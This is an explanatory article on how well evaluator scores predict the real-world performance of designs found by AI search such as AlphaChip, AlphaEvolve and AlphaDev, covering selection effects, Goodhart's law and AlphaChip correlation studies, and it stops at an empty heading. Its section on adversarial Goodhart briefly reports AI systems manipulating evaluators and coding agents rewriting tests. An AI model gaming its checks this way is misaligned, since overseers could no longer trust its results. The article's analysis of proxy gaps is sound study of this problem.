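# How well evaluator scores predict the deployed performance of AI-discovered designs

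## Evaluators, proxies and deployment

AI design search produces engineering designs automatically. One program proposes many candidates, a second program scores each one, and the search continues from those that score best. Engineers have used it to lay out computer chips, write the rules data centers use to assign jobs to machines, and speed up small pieces of code that run very often.

The second program is the evaluator. Engineers ultimately care about deployed performance, meaning how well a design does in a manufactured chip, a running data center or users' programs, but an evaluator can seldom measure that. It usually computes a proxy score instead, which is a number that is quick to obtain and should rise and fall with deployed performance. The proxy gap is the difference between the gain in the score and the gain in deployed performance. Much of the public evidence on this gap concerns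 three systems from Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) introduced the system that Google now calls AlphaChip, which places the large blocks of a chip, such as memories, on its surface, a task called macro placement. A neural network produces a placement, a formula turns the placement into a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that later placements receive higher rewards.

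*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system of the same name that improves computer programs by having large language models rewrite parts of them. Google has applied it to open problems in mathematics and to parts of its own computing infrastructure, including a rule for scheduling jobs in data centers.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which uses reinforcement learning to build short routines one processor instruction at a time. AlphaDev mainly targets the small sorting routines that larger sorting programs call repeatedly.

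### The search loop

For searches in which a language model does the proposing, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, divide the loop into five parts:

1. A prompt generator assembles the problem statement, some background and a few earlier attempts.
2. A solution generator passes this prompt to one or more language models, which write a new candidate or revise an old one.
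3. The evaluator runs the candidate on a fixed set of workloads and computes a score.
4. A store keeps the candidate, its output and its score.
5. A selector picks some of the stored candidates for the next prompt.

The loop runs until a candidate scores high enough, the budget runs out or a researcher stops it.

In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each candidate with one or more numbers, where higher is better. The database keeps the best programs along with some that differ from them, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Users can also arrange the tests in stages, so that only candidates with promising results on the easy tests go on to the harder ones. This saves computing time, but it also eliminates designs that do badly on the first small test and would have done well in use.

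In AlphaChip, the network places one block per step and receives no reward until it has placed the last block. A fast approximate method then arranges the chip's small logic cells. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, a weighted sum of estimated wirelength, congestion and density. AlphaDev adds one instruction per step, and its reward combines correctness and speed.

In all three systems the score guides the search, so a quality that the evaluator leaves out has little influence on the result unless someone introduces it another way. Novikov and colleagues address this by letting AlphaEvolve use a separate language model to grade qualities that are hard to write into a scoring function, such as a program's simplicity.

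### Why the score is usually a stand-in

According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, commercial design tools take up to 72 hours to evaluate one chip placement, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take about 82 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore wanted a reward that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds. Manufacturing a chip for every candidate would be even less practical than running the commercial tools.

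Data center designs are hard to test on live machines partly because a poor scheduling rule wastes capacity that paying work needs. Cheng and colleagues give two more practical reasons to use simulators. A real system's code is often too large for a language model to process at once, and a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster. They argue that performance problems suit AI search because engineers can check a solution by running it on representative workloads. That check depends heavily on whether the workloads are in fact representative, and they acknowledge that it is hard to build a simulator of a complex system that is both cheap and faithful.

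Timing a short routine takes far fewer resources, but the total still adds up when a search generates many programs. During its search, AlphaDev used a neural network to predict how fast a routine would run, and Mankowitz and colleagues needed real timings for fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) say that a reward should be fast to compute, ideally taking less than a second, and should correlate strongly with the true objective. If the correlation is weak, they write, "we are solving the wrong problem". They advise averaging several rough measures that each correlate with the objective, so that the errors partly cancel. This helps to the extent that the errors are independent. If two estimates both ignore signal timing, for example, no weighted average of them will reveal a timing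 problem.

Kahng, Lienig and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning in Physical Design* that better accuracy usually takes more computation, and that the final timing analysis of a chip is too slow to run inside a tight optimization loop. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that reinforcement-learning placers still train mainly on wirelength, a faster proxy, and name the design of the reward as the primary reason these placers fall short of human experts.

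Some evaluators measure deployed performance itself, or something very close to it. Goldie and Mirhoseini report that when the task was to divide a neural network among several processors, the reward came from the measured runtime of one training step. In mathematics the match can be exact, because there may be nothing to deploy beyond the result itself. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, AlphaEvolve's evaluator checks that the graph has the property and returns its size.

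### From cheap scores to real use

Engineers usually place one or more intermediate checks between the score that guides a search and the performance people want. Each check is slower and more realistic than the one before.

| Case | Score during the search | Check before release | Deployed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip placement | Proxy cost | Post-route metrics | Manufactured chips |
| Job scheduling | Simulator on past workloads | Workloads that the search did not use | The whole fleet of machines |
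| Library code | Microbenchmark, a timing test of one small routine | Whole programs | Users' machines |

**Chips.** Once the search finishes, engineers fix the large blocks in place and hand the layout to a commercial tool. The tool places the logic cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal and routes all the wires. It then reports the post-route metrics: wirelength, power, area and timing. The timing metrics are worst negative slack (WNS), the amount by which the slowest signal path misses the clock deadline, and total negative slack (TNS), the sum of these amounts over all late paths.

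Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of such a tool the "true reward" and treat it as "ground truth". However, their published figures were measured when the tool had done only global routing, a coarse plan of where the wires will run. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) point this out in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and take their own measurements later, after full routing and a final round of optimization. They also call their results the "true reward", so the term refers to measurements from two different stages of the design flow.

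The layout tool's timing report can show a signal arriving on time when the more careful tool that engineers use for sign-off, the final approval before manufacture, shows it arriving late. Kahng and colleagues explain that engineers must either go back and repair the layout or build in a safety margin that takes up area and power. Engineers call the sign-off tool "golden", but it also works from a model. Sign-off rests largely on static timing analysis, which adds up delays along each path without running the circuit. *Designs and methodologies for post-silicon timing characterization* explains that this analysis depends entirely on models of how fast the individual logic gates switch.

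Chips often need revision after they are first manufactured. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no revision before production. The figure for 2024 was 14.4%. The survey had 604 qualified participants in total, who attributed failures to logic errors, firmware, security, power, clocking and timing. These results suggest that no pre-manufacture check should be treated as final, but they do not measure the accuracy of post-route metrics, because many of the faults are unrelated to block placement.

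**Scheduling.** AlphaEvolve searched for a scheduling rule that did well in Google's simulator, which replays historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in the company's data centers. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best rule on more recent data that the search had not seen, before Google deployed it across the fleet and measured its performance again. The held-out test guards against a rule that happens to suit the old snapshots, but not against a fault in the simulator itself if the same simulator replays the new data. The fleet measurement covers the jobs of only one period, so it is still a proxy for how the rule will perform on future jobs.

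**Code.** The first proxy in AlphaDev's chain is the number of instructions in a routine. This tracks running time well in routines without branches (points where the program chooses between two paths) but poorly in routines with them, so Mankowitz and colleagues had to time the branching routines. Their benchmark runs a routine on 10,000 random inputs, repeats this 1,000 times across several machines and takes the fifth percentile of the running times, which is close to the fastest. They reason that most disturbances, such as interruptions by other processes or data missing from the processor's fast memory, can only slow a run down. This is a sensible way to compare two routines under controlled conditions, but users' programs are subject to those disturbances, and their data are often not random.

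The gain is also smaller for the whole program than for the routine alone. If a program spends 5% of its time sorting and a new routine cuts sorting time by a fifth, the program finishes 1% sooner. Users may not see even that gain, depending on their processors, their compilers and how often they sort short lists.

### Correct, and better in use

An evaluator may have to assess both whether a candidate design is correct and whether it is better in use than what it would replace. These two assessments deserve different amounts of trust.

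Correctness can sometimes be proved or tested completely. For routines that sort a fixed number of elements, AlphaDev's evaluator tries every input order, which means six orders for three different numbers and 120 for five. These routines only compare and move values, so their behavior depends on the values' order and not their size. A short list of cases therefore covers every possible input, though the list must be somewhat longer to include ties.

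Engineers can also design a system so that a candidate cannot produce an invalid result. Google's scheduler first identifies the machines that are free and able to run a job, and AlphaEvolve's rule only ranks those. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that lacks the memory for it. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues note in *Barbarians at the Gate* that with a load balancer, a program that spreads tasks over several machines, it is easy to check that every task was assigned to a machine.

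Not all correctness tests are this strong. AlphaDev's evaluator tested a routine for decoding a common data format with 80 inputs chosen to cover typical cases, so it could miss an error on an unusual input. AlphaEvolve's evaluator checked some machine-generated code by comparing outputs on random inputs during the search, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

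A proof of this kind cannot show that a design is better in use, because that is an empirical claim about particular machines and particular work, both of which change. Matrix multiplication, another problem AlphaEvolve has been applied to, is an example. A mathematician can prove that a method gives the right product and count exactly how many multiplications it needs. But whether it runs faster on a given processor depends on memory traffic and on what the hardware does well, so someone has to time it. The result may not hold on the next generation of processors, although the proof still will.

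### Level errors and ranking errors

A proxy score can mislead about how good designs are, or about which design is best.

Suppose a simulator predicts that scheduling rule A will recover 2% of a data center's capacity and rule B 1%. In use, A recovers 1% and B 0.5%. This is a level error. Both gains are half the predicted size, but A is still the right choice. Now suppose the simulator predicts 2.0% for A and 1.8% for B, but in use A recovers 0.9% and B 1.3%. This is a ranking error. The search keeps A, although B would recover another 0.4% of the data center's capacity.

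Level errors do least harm when the only decision is which candidate to keep. Goldie and Mirhoseini trained on the square root of the measured runtime because raw runtimes varied too widely for learning to go smoothly. Taking the square root changes the scores but preserves their ranking. Level errors matter more when deciding whether to deploy a design at all. For example, if installing rule A cost as much as 1.5% of capacity is worth, the predicted 2% would justify installing it, but the actual 1% would not.

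A common summary of ranking errors is Kendall's tau, a correlation that uses only the order of the designs. To compute it, take every possible pair of designs and ask whether the two measures agree on which is better. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. Here are four invented chip placements, with lower numbers better in both columns:

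| Placement | Proxy cost | Power after routing (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| D | 1.00 | 3.9 |

Four designs make six pairs. A and B are in opposite orders in the two columns, and the other five pairs are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order. Here that share is five sixths, or 83%. A tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0 means that half are, the same as coin tosses would give on average.

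Tau gives every pair of designs the same weight, but in a search, ranking errors among the best designs matter more. If the power figures had agreed with the proxy cost on the order of A and B (3.2 and 3.4 watts) and disagreed on C and D (3.9 and 3.6), tau would still be 0.67. An engineer who trusted the proxy cost and picked A would then get the design with the lowest power, whereas in the table as printed, A uses 0.2 watts more than B.

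## Why searching against a proxy produces a gap

A design's proxy score is P = T + E, where T is its true value (its deployed performance) and E is the evaluator's error. Even if E averages zero and does not depend on T, a search that keeps the design with the highest P tends to keep one with a positive E. This selection effect occurs because an overrated design is more likely to rank first than an underrated one with the same true value.

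### The selection effect with normal errors

The effect is easy to calculate when T and E both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Measure both from the average design, so that each has a mean of zero. The expected value of T at a given score p then lies on a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. Because T and E are independent, the covariance is just var(T), and the variance of P is var(T) + var(E). This gives:

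expected true value at score p = p × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

The fraction on the right is the square of the correlation between proxy score and true value, so it lies between 0 and 1. With a correlation of 0.7, about half of a design's lead in the score is real.

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half and proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 10 designs therefore scores about 2.2 (1.54 × 1.41) and is worth about half that, or 1.1.

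| Designs scored | Best proxy score | True value of that design | Gap | True value found by an error-free evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Under these assumptions, a longer search increases both the gap and the true value of the selected design, so a widening gap doesn't mean the designs are getting worse. The evaluator's errors do make the search less efficient. Scoring 1,000 designs with this evaluator yields a true value of 2.3, which an error-free evaluator would reach with fewer than 60.

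*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a manager who takes it at face value will overestimate the option's value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

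The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. It averages 0.54 when neighboring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who first published 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error. The chance of choosing the best option is one in three when all are equal, 73% at one standard deviation, and 98% at three. Late in a design search, most candidates are small variations on one good design, so the options are probably close together.

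Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the scores about how much true values vary. For normal distributions, this means multiplying each score by the fraction above. If every candidate has the same error variance, the adjustment corrects the predicted gain without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose routine A scores 2.0 on a long benchmark with an error variance of 0.25, and routine B scores 2.4 on a short one with an error variance of 1. If var(T) is 1, A's expected true value is 1.6 and B's is 1.2, so A is the better choice.

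Part of E may be noise that changes from run to run, such as variation in timing. Another part may be a fixed mistake about the design, such as a delay that the simulator leaves out. Timing the winner again produces new noise, which removes the part of the selection effect caused by noise. Rerunning a deterministic simulator returns the same score, so the fixed mistake remains.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the normal model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They compared the share of the winner's lead that was real with the share the formula predicts, across nine settings, with test sets of 8 to 256 questions. The two shares differed by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the scores' reliability where a few rewrites were disastrous, probably because such rewrites increase var(T) without making the good ones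 easier to tell apart.

### When further search stops helping

In the normal model more search always helps, if only slowly. That depends on very large errors being very rare.

Suppose instead that the evaluator is exact, except that one design in 1,000, regardless of its true value, triggers a bug that adds 10 to its score. True values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, as before. The highest-scoring of 100 designs has an average true value of about 2.3, because usually none of the 100 triggers the bug. Among 1,000 designs, at least one triggers it 63% of the time, and a design that does then gets the top score almost regardless of its true value. The longer search therefore lowers the winner's average true value to about 1.4.

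Heavy-tailed errors cause a similar problem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. When a score is the sum of a design's true quality and an independent error, and the error has a much heavier tail, most of a very high score usually comes from the error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. As the score required for selection increases, the average true value of the selected designs rises, then drops sharply until it is no higher than the average of all designs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result of this kind for errors with a sufficiently heavier tail than the true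 values. It also proves that with light-tailed, independent errors, the expected true value keeps rising, provided that true value has no upper limit.

A high overall correlation offers little protection in the power-law case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of designs can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A search that keeps one design in 1,000 is ten times more selective than one that keeps the top 1%. However, they also show that if true value has the heavier tail, the top scorers are mostly excellent designs and the proxy works very well among them.

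The error may also depend on the design. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an evaluator whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but are heaviest-tailed for the worst designs. Selecting for ever higher scores then lowers the expected true value of the selected designs without limit.

They also simulate a less contrived example, in which the evaluator has one parameter wrong. The candidates are 100,000 versions of a content-recommendation algorithm, and the evaluator underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what users ask for next. The correlation between score and true value is 0.8, but the highest-scoring version has a true value of only 986, less than 2% of the best version's 56,539.

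A search's rule for accepting changes can make a design worse even when measurement errors are normally distributed. Hu and Tang consider a loop that replaces the current design whenever a modified version scores better. Suppose a change makes the design worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the log records an average gain of 0.53e although the design is worse by e. If all the proposed changes are about equally harmful and the loop draws fresh test cases each time, performance drifts downward while every accepted change looks like a gain.

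*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reports a result that may reflect this kind of over-selection. The search was for transformations to use in training image classifiers. It scored candidates after one pass through the training data, but the outcome of interest came after 20 passes. On one dataset, the correlation between score and outcome was 0.76, and the methods with the highest average scores generally had the best outcomes. In another setting, the correlation was about zero, and brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average score of five methods but the lowest average outcome. The near-zero correlation would explain why high scores did not lead to better outcomes, but with only five methods, brute-force search could have come last by chance.

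### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The selection effect is one of several mechanisms that people group under Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect itself. A sorting routine that wins a timing benchmark probably won partly because of lucky runs. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact measure has this problem, even a well-chosen one.

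In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches designs unlike those on which people judged the proxy, and the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, estimated wirelength may track routed wirelength well in ordinary chip layouts. If a search keeps pushing the blocks together to shorten the estimate, the wires run out of room and must take detours that the estimate doesn't count. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary designs contain little sign of a sharp change.

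Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that the search does not preserve. Skilled programmers may write routines that are both short and fast, so length predicts speed among human-written routines. But a search can shorten a routine by replacing four quick instructions with one slow one, which makes it no faster. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in which a program that grades chatbot answers gives long ones higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

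Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If customers choose processors by a published benchmark, a manufacturer has reason to tune its compiler to that benchmark, which makes the score a worse predictor of performance on customers' own programs. An AI system that proposes designs can act like the manufacturer if it manipulates the evaluator instead of doing the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that its results are unlikely to capture this variant, because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting the tests as a typical pattern among coding agents.

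### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Choosing between two designs takes only the difference in their scores:

P(A) − P(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [E(A) − E(B)]

If the two errors are equal, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is exact, however large the errors are. If they are unequal, they can widen, narrow or reverse the apparent difference between the designs. *Input uncertainty and indifference-zone ranking and selection* (Song, Nelson and Hong, 2015) analyzes this problem for simulators whose inputs come from limited data.

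Suppose a simulator predicts that jobs will take 40 milliseconds under scheduling rule A and 44 under rule B. If it leaves out 5 milliseconds of startup time for every job, the real times are 45 and 49, and A is still 4 milliseconds faster. If it instead leaves out 2 milliseconds for each transfer between machines, and A makes five transfers per job while B makes one, the real times are 50 and 46, and B is faster.

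An error can therefore become a ranking error only if it differs between candidates; otherwise it is only a level error. Hu and Tang count only the part of the error that differs between candidates when they calculate how much of a winner's lead over its rivals is real.

Song and Nelson's *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation* gives the example of a warehouse manager choosing among four restocking rules. Each rule places an order when stock falls to 20 units, and the order brings stock up to 50, 55, 60 or 65 units, depending on the rule. True demand averages 26 units a day, and 55 is the cheapest level. It is also the cheapest in a simulation that assumes a demand of 25 or 27, but the cheapest level becomes 50 if the simulation assumes 24 and 60 if it assumes 28. Since 65 is not the cheapest at any of these values, the manager can rule it out without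 knowing the exact demand.

Running this simulator for longer would not help, because the mistake is in its input. Song and Nelson note that when two designs differ by less than some threshold, even unlimited simulation may not identify the better one with the desired confidence. The threshold rises with the uncertainty in the inputs, and its value is unknown.

Whether a given flaw matters can also depend on the workload. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduced flaws into a simulator of the systems that run large language models for users. One flaw, for example, was to ignore that several transfers may have to share a processor's network connection. The study then built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair have the same candidate designs and the same flaw, and differ only in workload. The flawed simulator recommends the same design for both, but according to the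 original simulator, that design is the right choice for only one. Knowing a simulator's flaws is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust its recommendation.

### Why the best designs are hard to rank

A proxy can correlate well with true value across all designs but only weakly among the highest-scoring ones, an effect statisticians call range restriction. These designs have similar proxy scores, but the part of their true value that the score does not predict varies as much as it does among other designs. The correlation is weaker because the score accounts for a smaller share of the variation in their true value.

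Let r be the correlation over all designs, and let u be the standard deviation of the proxy score within the selected group, divided by its standard deviation over all designs. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within the group is:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the overall correlation is 0.7 and a group has a quarter of the original spread, the numerator is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The denominator is √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.0625) ≈ √0.541 ≈ 0.735. The correlation within the group is therefore 0.175 / 0.735, or about 0.24.

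If scores are normally distributed, the scores of the top one in 2,000 designs have about a quarter of the full spread, and that is modest selection for an automated search. Much of the decline in correlation happens earlier, since it is already down to about 0.37 in the top tenth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors the correlation keeps falling toward zero, but extremely slowly. At a correlation of 0.7, the proxy puts about 75% of pairs of designs in the right order, and at 0.24 it does so for about 58%.

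These effects can occur even when the evaluator is as accurate for good designs as for bad ones. A proxy can help eliminate thousands of poor candidates but be of little use for choosing among the last ten. Researchers who test a proxy on randomly chosen designs will therefore overestimate how well it picks a winner, and those who test it only on finalists will underestimate how well it screens. The published correlations for AlphaChip come from a study restricted to placements with a low proxy cost, so they may underestimate how well the proxy screens out poor placements.

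### When the workload changes

An evaluator can be exact for the workload it uses and still mispredict deployed performance, because the design will run on a different workload. Under this distribution shift, the search selects designs for their performance on past work, although their true value depends on future work.

Suppose scheduling rule A saves 3% of capacity on overnight batch jobs and nothing on interactive jobs, while rule B saves 1.5% on both. In the historical data, 80% of the work is batch jobs, so A saves 2.4% overall and B saves 1.5%, and the search keeps A. A year later, batch jobs make up 40% of the work. A now saves 1.2% and B still saves 1.5%, so their order has reversed. The simulator's scores were accurate for the historical workload, but the change in workload acted as an error that differed between candidates.

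Tests on held-out data from the same period would also have favored A, because those data contain the same mix of jobs. Newer data help to the extent that the mix has already begun to change. When the workload shifts, an existing flaw in the simulator that previously made no difference to the choice may also come to decide it, as the pairs built by Hwang and colleagues illustrate.

Deploying a design can change the workload. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that this is a basic weakness of testing algorithms on fixed historical data. For example, if a new scheduling rule starts large jobs sooner, users may begin to submit more of them. The historical data cannot include that response because the rule was not in use when the data were collected.

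### The size and shape of the error

All of these results assume a distribution of errors, which engineers do not know for a real evaluator. The search records only P, the sum of T and E, so the same proxy scores can come from different combinations of true values and errors. For example, if the proxy scores have a variance of 2, the true values could have a variance of 1.8 and the errors a variance of 0.2, in which case 90% of a winner's lead is real. The two variances could also be the other way round, in which case 10% is real.

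Kwa and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of how errors are distributed in two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The distributions of scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors have light tails too. Their results on selecting for high scores also assume that the errors are independent of true quality, which the researchers doubt. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without that assumption, but applying any version to a particular evaluator still requires data on its errors.

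Getting those data means measuring deployed performance, or something much closer to it than the proxy, for a sample of designs. The sample should include some of the search's top scorers, since ordinary designs may reveal little about errors among them. The sample may also need to be large. In the earlier example, where one design in 1,000 triggers a bug, a study of 100 randomly chosen designs would miss the bug 90% of the time and show a perfect correlation.

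## Correlation studies of AlphaChip's proxy cost

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have run two studies on the same processor design to measure how closely the ranking of placements by AlphaChip's proxy cost matches their ranking by post-route metrics. Three researchers who co-wrote the original AlphaChip paper published objections to the first study, and the second study answers some of them.

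### The formula

Google released AlphaChip's code under the name Circuit Training, but it supplied the part that computes the proxy cost only as a compiled program. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed the formula by reverse engineering, with some help from Google engineers:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

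The wirelength term is a weighted average over all nets, where a net is a set of pins that must be wired together. For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that encloses the pins and divides the rectangle's width plus height (half its perimeter) by the chip's width plus height. Nets that stand for several connections get more weight in the average. On a chip 1,000 micrometers square, a net that spans 200 by 100 micrometers has a normalized length of 300/2,000, or 0.15.

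To measure density, the program lays a grid over the chip, computes how full each cell is, and averages the fullest 10% of cells. The code then halves this average before applying the weight γ, according to *Our Progress*, a public log kept by TILOS, the research institute that hosts the San Diego project.

To calculate congestion, the program estimates how much of each grid cell's wiring space the large blocks and wires use. It makes separate estimates for horizontal and vertical wires, then averages the highest 5% of all the values. The program assumes simple routes for the wires. For example, it gives a net that joins two grid cells one L-shaped path and ignores a net that stays inside a single cell. According to TILOS, the AlphaChip paper describes an average over the top 10%, not 5%, a discrepancy that TILOS considers minor.

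The weights differ more. The table applies three published weight settings to one placement from the San Diego data. That placement has a wirelength term of 0.1045, a density term of 0.5063 and a congestion term of 0.9417.

| Setting | Density weight γ | Congestion weight λ | Proxy cost | Share due to wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.119 | 88% |
| Circuit Training default | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.082 | 10% |
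| San Diego studies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.829 | 13% |

If Mirhoseini and colleagues scaled the three terms as the public code does, their cost mostly estimated wirelength, while the other two costs mostly estimate crowding. A correlation measured with one setting may therefore not hold for another.

More emphasis on the wirelength term does not guarantee shorter wires. In the 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues tried the three settings on two older benchmark designs. On one, they used simulated annealing, a classical search method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Lowering the weights from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the wirelength term by 13%, but after a placement program had positioned the individual logic cells, the total half-perimeter wirelength was 11% higher. Density and congestion had both risen, which may have forced cells apart. When AlphaChip searched the same design, the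 same change made the wires 4% shorter.

The formula's largest omission is timing. It counts a micrometer of wire on the slowest signal path the same as a micrometer on a path with time to spare, although only the first affects WNS. Mirhoseini and colleagues described giving the neural network some related information, the number of registers between two parts of the circuit, but the public code records only direct connections. The formula also leaves out how often each wire switches, which affects power, and how the commercial tool later resizes logic gates and adds new ones to speed up slow paths.

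The program's treatment of logic cells is another source of error. It groups them into square clusters and computes the cost from the clusters' approximate positions, but the commercial tool discards these positions and places every cell from scratch.

The *macro place challenge 2026* still uses this formula. Under its rules, all entries are ranked by this cost, with weights of 0.5, and only the top seven go through a full design flow.

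### Fifteen placements at 45 nanometers

The 2023 study used Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 memory blocks, in an academic version of 45-nanometer technology. Four AlphaChip training runs had produced about 40 placements with a proxy cost below 0.9. Cheng and colleagues divided these into narrow bands of proxy cost and drew 15 at random, one or two from each band. They then ran each through routing and final optimization in a commercial tool.

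| Post-route metric | Tau with proxy cost | Pairs in the same numerical order | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 63% | 1.3 |
| Power | 0.048 | 52% | 0.2 |
| WNS | 0.200 | 60% | 1.0 |
| TNS | 0.048 | 52% | 0.2 |

The last column compares each result with chance. Even if proxy cost had nothing to do with a metric, tau would seldom be exactly zero in a small sample. With n placements and no association, its standard deviation is

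√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

which is 0.19 for 15 placements. None of the four results is as much as two standard deviations from zero. To reach that mark, a tau would have to be about 0.38, which means 69% of pairs in the same order. The formula also assumes independent placements, and placements from the same training run probably resemble one another, so the real margin for chance is likely to be wider.

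Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correlation is poor, but their sample is too small to distinguish a useless proxy from a moderately good one.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) interpret the same numbers as a weak but positive correlation between proxy cost and every metric except logic cell area, which AlphaChip treats as a fixed constraint. They add that proxies in machine learning often correlate only weakly with the goal, citing language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

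Their description fits wirelength and power, although neither result is distinguishable from zero. For timing, however, a positive tau means that the placement with the lower proxy cost tended to have the worse timing. Slack is negative when a signal arrives late, so a lower value is worse, and the published taus match TILOS's raw data only if the slacks keep their minus signs. The placement with the lower proxy cost had the worse WNS in 63 of the 105 pairs and the worse TNS in 55.

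TILOS also reports tau for the earlier stage at which Mirhoseini and colleagues took their measurements, when the tool has planned the wires only coarsely. At that stage, tau was 0.238 for wirelength, −0.067 for power, 0.287 for WNS and 0.238 for TNS. The timing correlations again have the wrong sign, and all four values are again within the range of chance, so the stage of measurement does not explain the result.

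In the raw data, power differed by less than 1% between the best and worst of the 15 placements, so misranking power matters little here. TNS varied much more, from 14 to 153 nanoseconds. An engineer who trusted the proxy would have done well, because the placement with the lowest proxy cost had the shortest wires and the third-best TNS. However, the placement with the second-lowest proxy cost had the worst WNS, and the one with the best timing ranked ninth by proxy cost and had the longest wires.

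### The cutoff

Goldie and colleagues also object that the 2023 study considers only proxy costs below 0.9 without giving a reason, and that this limit excludes most of the study's own results. The second point is correct, since four of the six placement methods that Cheng and colleagues compared on this version of Ariane produced a placement with a cost above 0.9. Cheng and colleagues say only that they looked at the regime of relatively low proxy cost.

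The objection has some merit, because restricting the range of proxy costs lowers the correlation. But placements with low proxy costs are the relevant ones when choosing among the finalists of a search.

The comparisons between placement methods allow a rough check over the full range of proxy costs. The 2023 study compared six placements of Ariane at 45 nanometers, and the later study compared seven at 7 nanometers. Pairing the placements within each study gives 36 pairs, and the placement with the lower proxy cost had the smaller TNS in 17 of them, about what chance would give. This is weak evidence because the methods differ in more than their proxy cost, but it gives no sign that the cutoff hid a link to timing.

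### Thirty placements at 7 nanometers

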